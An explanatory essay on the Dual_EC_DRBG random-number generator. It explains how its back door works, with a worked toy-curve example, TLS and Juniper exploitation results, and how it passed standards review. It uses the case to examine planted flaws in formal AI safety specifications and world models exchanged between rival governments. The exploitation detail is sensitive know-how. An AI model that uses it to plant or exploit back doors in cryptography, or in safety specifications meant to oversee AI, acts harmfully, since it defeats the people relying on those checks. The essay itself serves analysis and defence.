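# Dual_EC_DRBG and the risk of planted flaws in AI safety specifications shared by rival governments

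## Technical standards, back doors and formal AI safety specifications

A technical standard specifies how equipment or software must work, so that products from different makers can operate together and buyers know what they are getting. The drafter usually knows the subject better than most of the people who will depend on the standard. This is an ordinary division of labour among partners, but among rivals it makes it hard for a reviewer to decide whether to rely on the standard, because the drafter understands it better and might benefit from a weakness in it.

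Dual_EC_DRBG (Dual EC), a well-documented case from cryptography, is a random-number generator that the US National Security Agency (NSA) supplied and that American and international standards bodies published in the mid-2000s. Whoever chose its constants could predict its output, and so read messages it was supposed to protect.

Governments may one day face a comparable decision over artificial intelligence. Some researchers want to prove mathematically that an AI system is safe. Such a proof depends on a formal description of the world and a formal statement of what counts as acceptable. If rival governments shared those documents, each would sometimes have to judge a part that the other had written. Below, the contributor is the government that supplies the part, and the reviewer is the government that decides whether to accept it.

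### Random numbers in encryption

Encryption scrambles a message with a key, a secret number that the sender and recipient share. The methods are mostly public, so the message's secrecy depends on keeping the key secret. A typical key has 128 or 256 bits (binary digits), and an eavesdropper who had to try 2^128 possibilities would never finish. But the key's length provides this protection only if every possible key is about equally likely.

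Computers cannot produce randomness by calculation alone. A generator like Dual EC therefore starts from a seed, a short number gathered from a physical source such as electrical noise, and expands it into as many random-looking bits as the user wants. It keeps a secret number called its internal state. At each step it computes an output from the state and then replaces the state with a new one. The methods for both computations are public, so anyone who learns the state at one moment can compute all the later output. A secure generator must therefore make it infeasible to work out the state from the output.

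An eavesdropper who can predict a random number generator's output does not need to attack the cipher. When a browser opens a secure connection to a website, it generates random numbers, sends some unencrypted to mark the session as new, and uses others to make the secret key. If the eavesdropper can work out the generator's state from the unencrypted numbers, they can run the generator forward, obtain the key and decrypt the traffic without either side noticing.

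Failures of this sort can stay hidden for a long time. In 2006 a maintainer of the Debian operating system accidentally weakened its copy of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, by removing some lines of code. For almost two years, affected machines could produce only about 32,000 different keys of any given type and size. The keys looked normal, but anyone who learned of the flaw could exploit it.

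### Elliptic curve points and their multiples

Dual EC relies on a calculation that is easy to do but, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to reverse. The calculation uses points on an elliptic curve, which is the set of points (x, y) that satisfy an equation of the form y² = x³ + ax + b. Cryptographers work with these curves in arithmetic modulo a prime number p, where numbers return to 0 on reaching p, much as the hours on a clock start again after twelve.

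Adding two points on the curve gives another point on the curve. With ordinary numbers, a straight line through the two points meets the curve again at a third point, and reflecting that point in the horizontal axis gives the sum. The formulas for this construction also work modulo p, though the sum can no longer be found by drawing a line. Adding d copies of a point Q gives the multiple dQ.

On the curve y² = x³ + 2x + 2 modulo 17, the point Q = (5, 1) has the multiples 2Q = (6, 3), 3Q = (10, 6) and 4Q = (3, 1). The multiples follow no visible order and start to repeat after nineteen. On a curve this small, anyone can find which multiple of Q equals (3, 1) by listing them. P-256, a widely used curve, has close to 2^256 points. Computing a multiple dQ is still quick, because repeated doubling (Q, 2Q, 4Q, 8Q and so on) reaches any multiple in about 500 additions at most.

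Recovering d from Q and dQ, which cryptographers call the elliptic curve discrete logarithm problem, is much harder. For a well-chosen curve, the best published method takes about 2^128 steps on an ordinary computer. A machine that carried out a billion billion steps a second would need about ten trillion years. Nobody has proved that no faster method exists, and a large enough quantum computer would solve the problem quickly, but it was hard in practice while Dual EC was in use.

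### Back doors and the bodies that write standards

A back door is a deliberately placed weakness that lets someone who knows of it defeat a system's protection. A crude example is a secret factory password. Anyone who finds it can use it, including the enemies of whoever put it there.

Elliptic curves permit a more selective back door. The Dual EC standard lists two points, P and Q. Anyone who knows the number d for which P = dQ can predict the generator's output, and everyone else has to solve the discrete logarithm problem first. A secret number that makes a back door usable in this way is called a trapdoor value. An exclusive back door is one that is useless without the trapdoor value, even to someone who knows that the back door exists. Some d exists for any two points on the curves that Dual EC uses, so its existence is not evidence that anyone planted a back door. The danger is that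 somebody may know d, and examining P and Q cannot show whether anyone does.

A government that hid a factory password in a standard it shared with a rival would expose its own systems as soon as the rival found the password. That is a fair reason to expect restraint, but it largely disappears if the back door is exclusive, because only the government that planted it can use it.

To plant this kind of back door, a designer needs influence over the constants in a standard, which several bodies help set. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Department of Commerce, writes the cryptographic standards for the unclassified systems of federal agencies. Companies that sell to the government also follow these standards, as does much of the world. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) is a private non-profit organisation that accredits committees to write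 standards, including a committee for the financial industry. At the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), in Geneva, national standards bodies vote on drafts. One design can pass through all three organisations, as Dual EC did.

The NSA takes part in NIST's standards work because it has the expertise and because US law requires NIST to consult it. The agency wants strong standards to protect the government's own communications, but it also intercepts foreign communications, so it has a reason to want some standards weak. A reviewer cannot tell which purpose the NSA had in mind for a design just from knowing that the NSA supplied it.

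### Guaranteed safe AI

The AI documents that might one day need such a review come from a research programme set out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024). The paper argues that testing alone cannot give enough assurance about AI systems in safety-critical roles, because testers may miss a serious failure and any conclusion from tests assumes that later conditions will resemble the tested ones. It proposes instead that developers give a system a quantitative guarantee, built from a world model, a safety specification and a verifier.

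The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect the world. It is used to predict what would happen if the system took a given action, and it includes its own uncertainty. The safety specification is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable. It may set a limit on probability, for instance that the chance of a given harm stays below one in a million. The verifier is the program or procedure that checks whether the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The proof certificate is a checkable record that the verifier produces or accepts.

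Let M be the world model, S the specification and A the AI system. A typical certificate establishes that, if the world behaves as M describes, A violates S with probability at most some small number. It does not cover a world that differs from M, or harms that S leaves out. In one of the paper's examples, the specification requires a machine that makes DNA to order to refuse sequences that could help produce a pathogen, and the world model describes how molecular structure relates to disease. If the world model omits a dangerous family of sequences, the machine may synthesise them even though its certificate is valid.

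Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this dependence and give a simple way to estimate its effect. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a policy that provably satisfies the specification within the model will satisfy it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With an error rate of one in a thousand, this lower bound is about 90 per cent after a hundred steps and 37 per cent after a thousand. The calculation suits honest mistakes better than planted ones, since a contributor who knows where the error lies may be able to create the conditions in which it matters.

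World models can differ a great deal in how open they are to inspection. Dalrymple and colleagues rank them by how much safety each would give if it worked:

- Level 0: no explicit model. Assumptions about the world stay implicit in the training data and the code.
- Level 1: a trained simulator whose inner workings nobody can read.
- Level 2: a machine-learned system that generates probabilistic models of cause and effect. People test it by checking whether it gives enough weight to models that humans have made, such as those in the scientific literature.
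- Level 3: probabilistic models of cause and effect that human experts have audited in full, whether or not machine learning helped to produce them.
- Level 4: models that come with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of physical law. A sound abstraction is a simplified model that leaves out no behaviour the real system can show.
- Level 5: no world model, because the specification has to hold in every possible world.

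A reviewer can read a level 3 model line by line, but can do little with a level 1 model except feed it inputs and observe the outputs. Not everything can be modelled at the higher levels, so Dalrymple and colleagues expect real systems to mix them, with rigorous models of sensors and weaker ones of social behaviour. They doubt that anyone can write a model of human conduct that is both readable and highly accurate, and suggest that modellers instead specify a set of possible behaviours and require the proof to cover each one. Even a perfect model of physics would not be enough to predict whether a molecule is toxic to people, because that depends on facts about human cells that someone has to supply from data.

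The verifier is much easier to trust. Finding a proof can be extremely hard, but a program of a few hundred lines can check one, and each government could write its own checker. That leaves the world model and the specification as the main things to review. The reply to critics who think the world is too complex to model is that every approach to safety rests on assumptions, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a real but limited advantage for reviewers, since the constants in Dual EC were also explicit and published for anyone to examine.

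### Why governments might share specifications

Governments that mistrust each other have a reason to share safety specifications. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that a certificate lets one party show another that a system conforms to a specification which all of them can audit. They compare this with nuclear treaties, and note that governments could ratify several of these largely because each side could check that the others were not diverting nuclear activities to military ends. The comparison assumes that every party can audit the specification. This may be harder than counting missiles, because a government that checks proofs against a rival's world model may not know what the model leaves out.

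In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) ask how the United States and China could each confirm that the other was keeping an agreement, when either could use the resources of a state to cheat. They suggest that governments might ideally restrict dangerous development by approving a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risks are acceptable. But they judge the science of AI safety too immature for that, so they focus mainly on limits on computing power. They also consider having AI systems follow agreed principles, such as refusing to help break international agreements. They think this is probably feasible for 2024 systems with a few years of research, but possibly very hard for more capable ones.

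Turan, Collins and colleagues had earlier proposed a more ambitious plan, in which an international collaboration would build a comprehensive world model and the parties would then bargain over what to do with it. They suggested Nash bargaining, which picks the option that maximises the product of the parties' gains over what each would expect if they reached no deal. Without a deal, one party drawn at random would decide alone. The parties would use the shared model to help calculate their gains, so an error in the model could skew the bargain as well as the safety proof.

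### The position in December 2026

Safeguarded AI, the largest public effort to build the tools, has moved away from international agreement. It is a programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding body, and Dalrymple was its first director. In its original thesis, from early 2024, the programme aimed to build a consensus that powerful AI should reach the world only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies what it does. ARIA has since dropped a planned £18 million competition for specialised machine learning. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple wrote that general-purpose models were improving so fast that he expected them to acquire many of the needed abilities anyway.

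The second thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, followed in May 2026. In it Ammann, the new director, writes that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper "has become less likely". The programme now concentrates on open-source tools for formal modelling and proof, with cybersecurity as the first application. By December 2026 ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page listed a budget of £59 million and a call for teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, which a separate team of attackers would test.

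The programme still faces the reviewer's problem. Ammann expects that, as machines take over the search for proofs, trust will concentrate in the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people will have to audit carefully. She also lists as an open problem how a party that did not produce a proof can be confident that it applies to the system in question. Her examples are a regulator that receives a company's safety case and a team that builds on another team's component. Rival states would face a harder version of the same problem.

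Scientists from rival countries do agree on research priorities. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, whose lead writers include Casper and Mindermann (2026), has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including researchers at American AI companies and at Chinese universities and state-backed institutes. All of them took part as individuals, and the text describes itself as "not a policy document". It says that formal verification cannot give strong assurance about how frontier systems will behave with current models and methods. Its discussion of checking agreements across borders emphasizes hardware that could attest to what a computer is running without exposing trade secrets.

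The main development between governments is a dialogue that the United States and China agreed to in September 2026. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported the White House's statement that the dialogue would meet by November. The official texts, which ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes side by side, provide for an exchange of views on risks and benefits and a channel for communication about incidents. The U.S. text calls the subject "Super Intelligence" while the Chinese text calls it "AI", a small sign of how far the two sides are from common formal definitions.

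According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he looked forward to an exchange of best practices for testing advanced models before release at the next meeting, in Shenzhen later that month. He also confirmed the plan for a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents. Neither item involves a common world model or a formal specification, and as of December 2026 no rival governments appear to have adopted one. The exchange of testing practices is the closest item on the official agenda. If it led one side to adopt the other's tests, that side would have to check whether they had been designed to miss anything.

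## How the Dual EC back door works and who could use it

Dual EC is a short algorithm, and anyone with the standard can repeat its calculations. Someone who also has the trapdoor value d, which links the standard's two points P and Q, can calculate all later output from one piece of it.

### The algorithm

The best-studied version of the generator uses the curve P-256, on which each coordinate is a number of 256 bits. The internal state s is a number of the same size. If x(R) stands for the x-coordinate of a point R, one step of the generator consists of two calculations:

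- New state: multiply P by the old state and keep the x-coordinate, so that s becomes x(sP).
- Output: multiply Q by the new state, take the x-coordinate x(sQ), drop its top 16 bits and release the other 240.

The 240 released bits make 30 bytes. If a program asks for more, the generator repeats the step.

An eavesdropper who has all of x(sQ) can find the point sQ from the curve equation. Recovering s from sQ would mean solving the discrete logarithm problem, and the difficulty of that problem protects the state as long as nobody knows how P and Q are related.

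Now suppose that P = dQ and that the eavesdropper knows d. They can multiply the point sQ by d:

d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP

The x-coordinate of sP is the generator's next state, from which the eavesdropper can compute everything that follows using public formulas, without knowing s. Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, researchers at Microsoft, described this attack publicly in 2007. It only works forwards, because going back from a state to an earlier one would again require a discrete logarithm.

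Whoever chooses the points can easily arrange to know d, and the points will still look ordinary. A designer who is free to choose P picks a secret d and publishes P = dQ. In the standard, P is the curve's usual base point, so the only free choice was Q. In that case the designer picks a secret number e, publishes Q = eP and computes d as the inverse of e, the number that undoes multiplication by e on this curve.

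### A worked example

The small curve from the previous section, y² = x³ + 2x + 2 modulo 17, is enough to show the whole attack. Q is (5, 1), and its multiples repeat after nineteen. With d = 7, P = 7Q = (0, 6). This version of the generator drops no bits because the numbers are so small.

Suppose the generator starts in state 2. It computes 2P, which is 14Q = (9, 1), so the new state is 9. It then computes 9Q = (7, 6) and releases 7. The next two steps work in the same way:

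| Step | New state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x(2P) = 9 | x(9Q) = 7 |
| 2 | x(9P) = 16 | x(16Q) = 10 |
| 3 | x(16P) = 6 | x(6Q) = 16 |

An observer who knows that d is 7 sees only the first output, 7. Putting x = 7 into the curve equation gives y² = 359, which leaves 2 on division by 17. Two values of y have a square that leaves 2, namely 6 and 11, so the generator's point was either (7, 6) or (7, 11). The observer multiplies both by 7:

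- 7 × (7, 6) = (16, 13)
- 7 × (7, 11) = (16, 4)

Both results have the x-coordinate 16, so the next state is 16 whichever point was correct. This always happens because the two candidates are mirror images, and so are their multiples. From state 16, the observer computes the second output, x(16Q) = 10. The next state is x(16P) = 6, which gives the third output, x(6Q) = 16.

On the same curve, a designer could have started from P = (0, 6), picked e = 11 and published Q = 11P = (5, 1). Since 7 × 11 = 77 = 4 × 19 + 1, the inverse of 11 modulo 19 is 7, so the designer knows d = 7.

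### The bits that the generator drops

On P-256 the observer sees 240 of the 256 bits of x(sQ) and has to guess the other 16, which gives 2^16, or 65,536, possibilities. About half of these are not the x-coordinate of any point on the curve. Each of the others belongs to two mirror-image points, and the observer needs to try only one of them, which leaves about 32,768 candidate points. The observer multiplies each candidate by d, computes the output that would follow, and compares it with the actual next output.

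Two more bytes of output are usually enough to rule out nearly all the wrong candidates. Checkoway, Fredrikson and colleagues (2014), in *On the Practical Exploitability of Dual EC in TLS Implementations*, expected one or two candidates to survive this check and never saw more than three. An independent demonstration program by Aris Adamantiadis did this work in about 18.5 seconds on one processor core, and the team's faster version of it took 3.7 seconds.

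An attacker could speed this up further by choosing a d that is quick to multiply by, such as one with few 1s in its binary form. But someone else might find a d that is too simple, and could then use the back door too. Checkoway and colleagues therefore used a random d, so their timings are slower than an attacker who took that risk could achieve.

Each additional dropped bit would have doubled the number of guesses. If the generator had dropped 128 bits instead of 16, guessing them would have taken as long as solving the discrete logarithm problem. *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) likewise notes that releasing far fewer bits per step would have closed the standard's back door, even to someone who knew d. The attack depends as much on the number of dropped bits, which looks like a minor matter of efficiency, as on the choice of Q.

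### Additional input and the 2007 revision

The standard allows a program to mix fresh additional input into the state each time it requests random bytes, such as the time of day or a reading from a physical source. The generator hashes this input, which scrambles it into a number h of fixed length. It then combines h with the state using exclusive-or, written ⊕, which flips each bit of the state where h has a 1.

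NIST published the standard in June 2006 and revised it in March 2007. The two versions of Dual EC differ by one step, which matters when a program uses additional input. Suppose a request has just produced output from state s. The next request then computes its new state as follows:

- 2006 version: x((s ⊕ h)P)
- 2007 version: x((t ⊕ h)P), where t = x(sP)

An attacker who knows d can compute sP from the output. In the 2006 version, this is not enough to find the next state, because the generator XORs s with h before multiplying by P. The attacker does not know s, and there is no obvious way to get from sP to (s ⊕ h)P, even knowing h. An input as predictable as a clock reading could therefore stop the attack from carrying over from one request to the next. The protection failed when a single request produced more than 30 bytes, because the generator then ran twice with no fresh input in between.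 The attacker could use the first block of output to find the state behind the second.

In the 2007 version, the generator updates its state once more at the end of every request, replacing s with x(sP), which the attacker can compute. The next request mixes h into that value, so the attacker only has to guess h. If the input is a clock reading, guessing the microseconds may take up to a million tries. The attack still fails if the input includes enough randomness that the attacker cannot observe.

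The official reason for the change was "backtracking resistance", which means that someone who steals the state from memory should not be able to work out earlier random numbers. The 2006 version had a small defect of this kind because it kept s in memory after using it, so a thief could recompute the most recent output. The 2007 version fixes this, but Bernstein and colleagues describe a simpler and more efficient fix, in which the generator releases its output, immediately mixes in the next additional input and only then updates the state. With that order, the attacker would still have had to get from sP to (s ⊕ h)P.

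The revision therefore had a legitimate purpose and also made the back door easier to use. This does not prove that anyone proposed it to help an attacker. A reviewer who checked only whether the revision served its stated purpose would have approved it. By 2015 the ISO standard contained the same change, according to Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG*, a website where several of the researchers involved collected their findings.

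### Experiments on web encryption

Knowing d is not enough to read encrypted traffic. The attacker also has to see enough consecutive output, and real programs release it in awkward pieces, throw some away or mix in other data. In April 2014, Checkoway and colleagues posted the results of a test that used points they had generated themselves to see whether the attack worked in real life. The following month, Richard George, a former technical director of the NSA's Information Assurance Directorate, said that he had challenged critics to do such a test and that nobody had done it.

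They studied Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that protects most web connections. At the start of a connection, the server sends the browser a session identifier of up to 32 bytes and a further 28 random bytes, all unencrypted. In the type of connection they examined, each side then picks a secret number, sends the other a public value computed from it, and combines its secret with the other's public value to obtain the same key. The attack aims to work out the server's secret number from the random values it sent unencrypted.

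The researchers tested four TLS libraries: OpenSSL, Microsoft Windows's SChannel, and the C and Java versions of BSAFE, which the company RSA sold. Nobody outside the NSA is known to have d for the standard's points, so the researchers picked a random e, computed a new point eP to replace Q, and derived the matching d. They then put the new point into each library. For BSAFE and Windows, they had to reverse-engineer the software without its source code, recompute tables of multiples, and bypass self-tests that would have detected the change. They then recorded connections to servers running the altered libraries and tried to decrypt the recordings.

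The researchers had to repair OpenSSL before they could test it. A fault in its self-test shut Dual EC down as soon as it started, although the library had passed government certification with Dual EC included. The fault suggests that nobody had used Dual EC in the public version of OpenSSL, but the researchers tested a repaired version because some company might have quietly made the same fix.

All the attacks succeeded. These are the worst-case times on a cluster of 16 processors:

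| Library and situation | Output the attacker can use | Candidates to test | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| BSAFE for C | 31 to 60 consecutive bytes | 30 × 2^15 | 0.04 |
| BSAFE for Java | 28 bytes | 2^31 | 63.96 |
| SChannel, with earlier connections recorded | 28 bytes | 2^31 | 62.97 |
| SChannel, with one connection recorded | 32 bytes, four of them altered | 2^33 | 182.64 |
| Repaired OpenSSL, process number and counter known | 32 bytes | 2^15, then 2^20 guesses of the input | 0.02 |
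| Repaired OpenSSL, only the counter known | 32 bytes | 2^15, then 2^35 guesses of the input | 83.32 |

The differences come from how each library handles random bytes, not from the elliptic curves. BSAFE for C stores leftover random bytes and uses them for the next request, so the session identifier and the random value after it form one unbroken stretch of output that always contains a complete 30-byte block. The attacker has to try up to 30 positions to find where the block begins, which takes only about two and a half seconds. BSAFE for Java builds its session identifier by copying part of the random value and adding fixed text, so the attacker has only 28 useful bytes. Having to guess the two missing bytes, as well as the two that Dual EC drops, multiplies the work by 65,536.

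In SChannel the server generates its secret number before the 28 random bytes, so an attacker cannot use those bytes to find it, because the attack predicts only later output. An attacker who has recorded earlier connections can start from one of them. An attacker with a single connection has to start from the session identifier, whose first four bytes SChannel replaces with their remainder on division by 20,000. About 2^18 original values fit any given remainder, which raises the attack time to three hours.

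OpenSSL was the only one of the four libraries that used additional input, and so the only one for which the outcome depended on more than d and computing power. The input consisted of the time, a counter and the process ID. Each unknown bit of the counter doubles the 83-minute search, so an attacker who knew little about the server could face a very long one.

None of the attacks depended on the 2007 revision. Two RSA libraries used the 2007 version but supplied no additional input. OpenSSL did supply it, but requested a 32-byte identifier, which was two bytes too long for the 2006 version to have stopped the attack. SChannel's programmers had apparently tried to follow the 2007 version, but their code computed the extra update and then discarded it. This made no difference because SChannel also supplied no additional input. The revision removed an obstacle that could have mattered in other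 software, but these tests do not show that it exposed anyone.

Even the slower attacks would be manageable for an intelligence agency. Checkoway and colleagues estimated that the electricity for a typical attack, except against OpenSSL, would cost between a thousandth of a cent and a dollar. They also estimated that about 100,000 processors, roughly the scale of the largest supercomputers at the time, could break a BSAFE or SChannel connection in under a second. The attacker only has to listen to the traffic, usually in one direction, and can break recorded connections years later. If the server signs its messages with DSA or ECDSA, two common methods, breaking a single connection also reveals its long-term signing key, which the attacker can use to impersonate the server.

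The number of people exposed is much less clear. An internet scan found the distinctive mark of BSAFE for Java on 720 of the 21.8 million servers that returned enough data to examine. The C version, the easiest to attack, leaves no such mark by default, so the scan could not count it. About 2.7 million servers appeared to run SChannel, but Windows uses Dual EC only if an administrator selects it. The experiments show what someone with d could do to a server that uses Dual EC, but not that anyone did it.

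### Extended Random

The 28 unencrypted random bytes in TLS are two short of a full 30-byte block of Dual EC output, so the attacker has to test about 2^31 candidates. In 2008 Eric Rescorla, of the company RTFM, and Margaret Salter, of the NSA, proposed an addition to TLS called Extended Random, which lets a browser ask the server for a much longer random value. That value would include a full block, which would reduce the number of candidates to about 2^15, and the extra bytes would confirm the right one immediately.

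Dual EC also has versions on two larger curves, P-384 and P-521, which release 46 and 63 bytes per step. With only 28 bytes visible, the attacker would have to guess at least 18 more, which is infeasible. A long enough Extended Random value would make these versions breakable too.

According to the proposal, the US Department of Defense wanted random values at least twice as long as the security level, for "cryptographic parity". Bernstein and colleagues argue that this makes no sense, because the public random values only need to avoid repetition. They calculate that a server which produced a billion billion values of the existing length would have less than one chance in 10^31 of repeating any. Secrecy depends on other numbers, which were already long enough. Their mathematical argument is persuasive, but a cautious official who wanted a round safety margin could also have given an unconvincing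 justification.

Extended Random was one of four similar proposals between 2006 and 2010, none of which became a standard. But Checkoway and colleagues found code for it in BSAFE for Java, switched off by a single variable, and the code worked when they changed that variable. In 2014 they had no evidence that RSA had shipped a version with it switched on, although in an earlier survey of web traffic, about one in 77,000 connections included a request for it. Their reported attack times do not depend on Extended Random.

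They conclude from the range of results that someone who plants a back door in a generator would benefit from also influencing the software and protocols around it. A reviewer who examines only one component can therefore miss changes elsewhere that make its weakness usable. For example, a longer public random value is harmless with a sound generator, but Dual EC is much harder to exploit if its output stays hidden.

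### The Juniper incident

The clearest evidence on whether such a back door stays under its owner's control comes from Juniper Networks, an American maker of network equipment. Its NetScreen devices ran an operating system called ScreenOS and provided virtual private networks (VPNs), which are encrypted tunnels for exchanging data, for example between two offices of a company. In December 2015 Juniper announced that it had found unauthorised code in ScreenOS that could let an attacker decrypt this traffic. Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues reconstructed the incident in *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident* (2016) by comparing successive versions of the software. They returned to the case in *Where Did I Leave My Keys?* (2018).

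Juniper added Dual EC to ScreenOS in October 2008, with its own Q in place of the standard one. When suspicion fell on Dual EC in 2013, the company assured customers that they were safe because it had generated its own points and because ScreenOS used the output of Dual EC only as a starting value for a second generator, X9.31, which produced the numbers that other parts of the system used.

Neither reason holds up. A point of Juniper's own is safe only if nobody knows the corresponding d, and by 2018 Juniper had not explained how it generated the point. The second generator would have been a good defence, because the attack needs the raw output of Dual EC. But it never ran in the default configuration, owing to a fault in the code:

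1. The main routine sets a counter to 0 and calls another routine to give X9.31 a new starting value.
2. That routine gets 32 bytes from Dual EC, puts them in a shared area of memory, copies them to X9.31 and sets the same counter to 32.
3. The main routine then reaches a loop that should fill the shared memory with X9.31 output, eight bytes at a time, until the counter gets to 32. The counter is already at 32, so the loop does nothing.
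4. The program that asked for random numbers reads the shared memory and finds the raw output of Dual EC.

The fault could not have occurred in the previous version of ScreenOS, where the counter was local to the main routine. It is hard to see in the code, and several experienced researchers who expected to find a bug in this routine missed it before Willem Pinckaers noticed it. An accredited laboratory had certified ScreenOS with X9.31 as its generator without detecting that X9.31 was not running.

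The 2008 release contained two more changes that helped an attacker. When two VPN devices agree on a key, each sends the other an unencrypted random value. Juniper lengthened its value from 20 bytes, which most devices on the internet sent, to 32. Recovering the state of Dual EC is impractical with fewer than about 26 bytes. Juniper also began to store these values in a queue, which the device filled before it generated its secret numbers. Since the attack can only predict numbers generated after the value the attacker sees, this order often allowed an attacker to break a connection without having seen any other connection.

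To check their analysis, the researchers bought a NetScreen device, installed a Q for which they knew d, and set up three VPN connections with different settings. They decrypted each connection from its own recorded traffic. The attack would have failed against some other configurations. In the older version of the key-exchange protocol, for instance, a strong password shared by the two devices protects the key even if the attacker knows the generator's state.

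As far as the researchers could tell, Juniper's own engineers made all the 2008 changes. Together the changes look suspicious, but the researchers could not establish why the engineers made them. The firmware alone cannot show whether they resulted from a plan, a customer's requirements or poor programming, and Juniper had declined to give details.

In 2012, someone with access to Juniper's source code made an unauthorised change, replacing the x-coordinate of Q and the expected answer in a self-test that would otherwise have failed. Nothing else had to change, because the 2008 release already exposed the raw output. Juniper distributed the altered code in its official releases from August and September 2012 until December 2015. In 2013 it told customers that ScreenOS used Juniper's own point, but the devices it was shipping at the time contained the intruder's point.

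The researchers did not identify the intruder. In 2018 they could say only that some organisation had gained the ability to alter Juniper's source code, and they presumed that it knew the d for its new point. They also could not say whether anyone had known the d for Juniper's original point. Juniper's first repair restored that original point, and the company promised to remove Dual EC only after the press reported the researchers' findings.

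### Exclusivity after a replaced constant

The NSA calls access that only it can use NOBUS, for "nobody but us". An exclusive back door like the one in Dual EC fits the term well in one respect. The Juniper incident also involved a back door that was not exclusive. In what was apparently a separate act, someone had by April 2013 inserted a fixed password into ScreenOS that gave full control of the device to anyone who extracted it from the software.

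But exclusive access to the Dual EC back door depends on the constant Q as well as on the secret d. By replacing Juniper's Q, the intruder gained access and shut out anyone who might have had it before, without having to steal or solve for the original d. The altered devices' output looked as random as before, so no test of it could have revealed the change.

*Where Did I Leave My Keys?* argues that Dual EC helped the intruder, even though someone who can edit a company's source code could add a back door to a product that has none. A new mechanism for decrypting traffic would normally require extensive changes, which reviewers are more likely to notice. With Dual EC in place, the intruder needed to change only a constant and a test value to get a back door that was hard to detect and that no one else could use. The password is a reason to doubt that Dual EC made much difference, since it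 too was a small addition. Juniper's use of its own Q probably made the changed constant easier to hide, because anyone could have compared a standard Q with the published value.

This weakens the argument that a government can plant an exclusive back door at no risk to itself. US federal agencies used NetScreen devices, and for about three years an unknown party could have read traffic passing through them by exploiting a generator that the NSA had designed. Even if a contributor keeps d secret indefinitely, it can lose control of the back door unless Q is also protected in every product that uses the design, including those made by companies it does not supervise. This danger gives a contributor a reason for restraint only if it takes the danger seriously, and a reviewer cannot assume that it will.

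## How Dual EC passed review, and where it could have been stopped

Between 2003 and 2007, people at ISO, ANSI and NIST all had chances to reject or repair Dual EC, and some noticed what was wrong. NIST did not advise against using it until September 2013.

Much of what is known about the decisions inside NIST comes from an inquiry that it requested afterwards. NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, an outside body that advises its director, published the results in *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), which includes individual reports by experts such as Edward Felten of Princeton University and Steve Lipner of Microsoft. John Kelsey, the NIST cryptographer who co-wrote the standard, has also described his own part frankly.

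### The American replacement for ISO's draft, 2003

X9, the ANSI-accredited committee for the financial industry, began work in 1998 on X9.82, a standard for random-number generation, but made little progress until about 2003. Kelsey recalled in *800-90 and Dual EC DRBG* that by then the standard was mainly a project of NIST and the NSA, with some help from CSE, the Canadian signals intelligence agency. The NSA contributed Dual EC that year.

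ISO was further along. By the summer of 2003 it had its own draft without Dual EC, and 19 of the 24 voting countries approved it. Most of the 150 or so comments were minor wording corrections. According to Bernstein and colleagues, only the United States objected to the whole document. The American member body said the draft lacked depth and attached a 153-page replacement based on X9.82, while admitting that X9.82 itself needed more work. The replacement included Dual EC with the same points P and Q that NIST later published.

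ISO accepted the substitution and issued its standard in 2005. The other countries had spent their effort on a text without Dual EC, and nobody had to argue to them for the generator itself, because it arrived as a few pages of a much larger document. A reviewer who receives a replacement text needs to treat it as a new submission and start again, which is hard to insist on when a committee has nearly finished.

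### Kelsey's question about Q, 2004

Don Johnson of Entrust presented Dual EC at NIST's public workshop on random numbers in July 2004. It was roughly a thousand times slower than the alternatives, but Johnson claimed it gave "increased assurance". NSA employees took part but did not present the generator, and none of the workshop documents named its designers. NIST had special permission to put the ANSI draft online for the event and took it down afterwards.

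Dual EC was said to offer extra assurance because it relied on the discrete logarithm problem. Breaking the other generators might require only a new trick against a cipher or hash function, the argument went, whereas breaking Dual EC would mean solving a problem that mathematicians had studied for years. This overlooks anyone who already knows how P and Q are related. Kelsey had to write up the argument for the ANSI draft. In his notes to colleagues, he said that he had reached "the limit of my competence", asked for help from "one of the NSA guys", and admitted a little further on that he was "really blowing smoke".

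On 27 October 2004 Kelsey emailed Johnson to ask where Q came from. Johnson replied within half an hour that P was the curve's usual base point and Q was in essence the public key for some random private key. That private key is the secret number e with Q = eP, and anyone who holds it can compute d. Johnson added that a public procedure could have produced Q instead, but that the NSA had "kyboshed" the idea and he was not allowed to discuss it publicly.

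Kelsey forwarded the reply to a colleague at NIST the same day. The reply showed that somebody had once held the number that makes the back door usable, and that the contributor had forbidden discussion of the obvious safeguard. No one had yet explained the attack to Kelsey, who wrote in 2014 that he "didn't catch why this was significant then". But a reviewer can object to a ban on discussing how a constant was made without knowing of any attack that depends on the constant.

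### Two warnings in 2005

Two members of the ANSI group, Daniel Brown and Scott Vanstone, had worked out the attack by January 2005. They belonged to Certicom, a Canadian company that held many patents on elliptic curve cryptography. On 21 January Certicom filed a provisional patent application explaining that the people who standardised or implemented the generator might hold information that would let them predict all its future output. The application also described how "trusted law enforcement agents" could use such a back door, and noted that web encryption begins with an exchange of unencrypted random values, which they could use for this purpose. As remedies, it proposed deriving Q by hashing a published string and dropping far more bits from each output.

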